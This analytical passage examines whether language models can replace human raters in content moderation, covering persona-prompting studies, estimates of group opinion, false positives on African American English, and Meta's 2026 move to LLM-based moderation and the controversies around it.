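The personas did not make the models label sexism as women or men do. In every model, the persona that agreed more with women also agreed more with men. GPT-4, for instance, matched men's labels better with a female persona (0.360) than with a male one (0.336). Age personas worked no better. GPT-4 agreed more with raters aged 18 to 22 when told it was over 45 than when told it was their age. Women's and men's labels agreed with each other at 0.477, higher than any model's agreement with either group.

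Das and colleagues compared labels produced under opposed personas, such as "Black" and "not Black", on 3,003 tweets and 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit. They call the share of labels that changed "annotator bias". The changes show that the wording of a prompt affects the labels. However, the study did not compare its personas with people from those groups, so it does not show that the model judges posts as real Black raters would. Some labels would probably also change if the same prompt were run twice.

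The study's accuracy figures suggest that mentioning a subject, such as religion or disability, can affect the labels more than the identity given. On the tweets, Llama 3.1 matched the human labels 55.2% of the time when told that it was Muslim and 54.8% when told that it was not. It matched them 80.6% of the time when told that it had a mental disability and 80.0% when told that it had no disability. Changing the persona from "not Muslim" to "no disability" must therefore have changed at least a quarter of its labels, although most people fit both descriptions. With either religious persona, it was less accurate than a program that labelled every tweet hateful, which would have been right 69% of the time.

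Das and colleagues suggest choosing the persona that best matches the human labels. That could improve accuracy, but it would also copy the standard of whoever labelled the data, here three graduate students in speech-language pathology.

A post's location may be a more useful cue, and platforms often know it. Masud and colleagues tested language models on 1,580 English posts that raters in five countries had labelled. Naming the country brought FlanT5-XXL's labels closer to those of local raters in all five. GPT-3.5's labels still agreed less with those from South Africa and Singapore than with those from the United States, Britain and Australia.

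### Estimating a group's opinion

Amin and colleagues asked models to predict what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, the same task they gave their human participants, rather than giving the models a persona. When the group was women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. A single model estimate was also more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group.

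This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no ratings are a very rough measure of opinion. Suppose 30% of women would call a comment toxic. If a platform estimates that share by asking one woman, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If it asks five, the error is 0.042. A model that always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04, so it is slightly more accurate than five women even though it is wrong by 20 percentage points. Asking 50 women would reduce the error to about 0.004, but asking the model 50 times would leave it at 0.04.

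Combining models from different developers helped only modestly, and the combinations were often less accurate than the best single model. Like human raters, different models can miss the same things.

Some models could reason step by step before answering, but this did not reliably improve their estimates and sometimes made them much worse, especially for non-binary people. After reading the models' reasoning, Amin and colleagues concluded that the models had often switched from estimating how many people would object to applying a definition of toxicity. This is a mistake if a platform wants to know a group's opinion. It might be useful to a platform that wants its own rules applied, but the experiment did not test this.

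The models also did worse on narrowly defined groups. On a set of chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each, the error of one model, GPT-OSS 120B, rose steadily as the researchers defined groups by more characteristics. The error was also larger for Black raters than for white raters. The test included no human guesses, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. Part of the rise may also come from using the average of a group's raters as the measure of its opinion, since a narrow group might include too few raters for a precise average.

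Amin and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which comments men and non-binary people would disagree on. People did this significantly better than most models. A platform that wants to protect a small group needs these predictions, because the group's opinion affects a decision only when it differs from everyone else's.

### Agreement with raters and errors on dialect

A model can agree with raters of every race equally well and still remove too many posts in AAE, because the race of a post's rater doesn't determine the dialect it was written in. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, 400 of them harmless posts in AAE, and its raters label every post correctly.

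| | Model that treats dialects alike | Model that over-flags AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE posts wrongly marked | 20 of 400 (5%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Errors on all other posts | 480 of 9,600 (5%) | 480 of 9,600 (5%) |
| Agreement with raters | 95.0% | 93.6% |

The second model wrongly flags eight times as many harmless AAE posts as the first, yet its overall agreement with raters is only 1.4 percentage points lower. If Black and white raters labelled the same posts, its agreement with both groups would fall equally, so comparing agreement by the raters' race would find no bias.

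The results of Brown and colleagues are therefore reassuring about whose opinions the models' labels resemble, but they provide little evidence about whose posts a model would remove. Testing that requires measuring false positive rates by dialect against carefully checked labels. Mire and colleagues found a drop in accuracy on AAE text, which is a reason to run such a test, though they measured preferences between chatbot answers. Sabadin and colleagues' audit of guard models showed that newer systems still have trouble with harmless text in general.

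### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta is already replacing human reviewers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently performed better than its current methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta will also rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its human reviewers.

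By June, language models had taken over about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) cites these figures from the *Financial Times* in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. Meta told the newspaper that the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations.

Even if the 13% figure is right, wrongful removals of AAE posts could have increased while total errors fell. The figure also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. These reviewers probably know the rules far better than ordinary users, but if they share a bias, model decisions that reflect it would not count as errors.

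heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the models Meta uses for moderation learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those records leave out people who never appealed. If speakers of a dialect expect to lose and seldom appeal, the training data will contain few examples of reviewers restoring their posts. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so tests of the earlier system may not apply to the new one.

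Some Meta employees object to the speed of the change. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that oversight was inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Staff also complained that Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* describes the change as promising, especially for languages with few reviewers, but asks for more data, published assessments and independent oversight.

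Meta's published figures are not detailed enough to settle the dispute. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. This does not show what share of removals were wrong, because most content is never at risk of removal. 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million wrongful removals.

Such statistics depend on how reviewers label the samples. In the same report, the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and procedures. Meta plans to use AI for these measurements too. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, the statistics will omit abuse that both fail to recognise.

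Several errors in the autumn of 2026 had political consequences, though it is unclear whether language models caused them. Wallace reports that on 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and then its network security systems, neither of which involves judging a post's content.

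In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before the October election. Meta blamed technical errors. The campaign of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, later complained of unequal treatment too. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and to explain how its AI tool handled content about each of them. Prosecutors said Meta had not fully complied and that the errors differed by candidate, which they considered hard to explain as a technical fault. Investigators with access to the system could test for unequal treatment by submitting the same posts with the candidates' names swapped and counting how often the decision changed.
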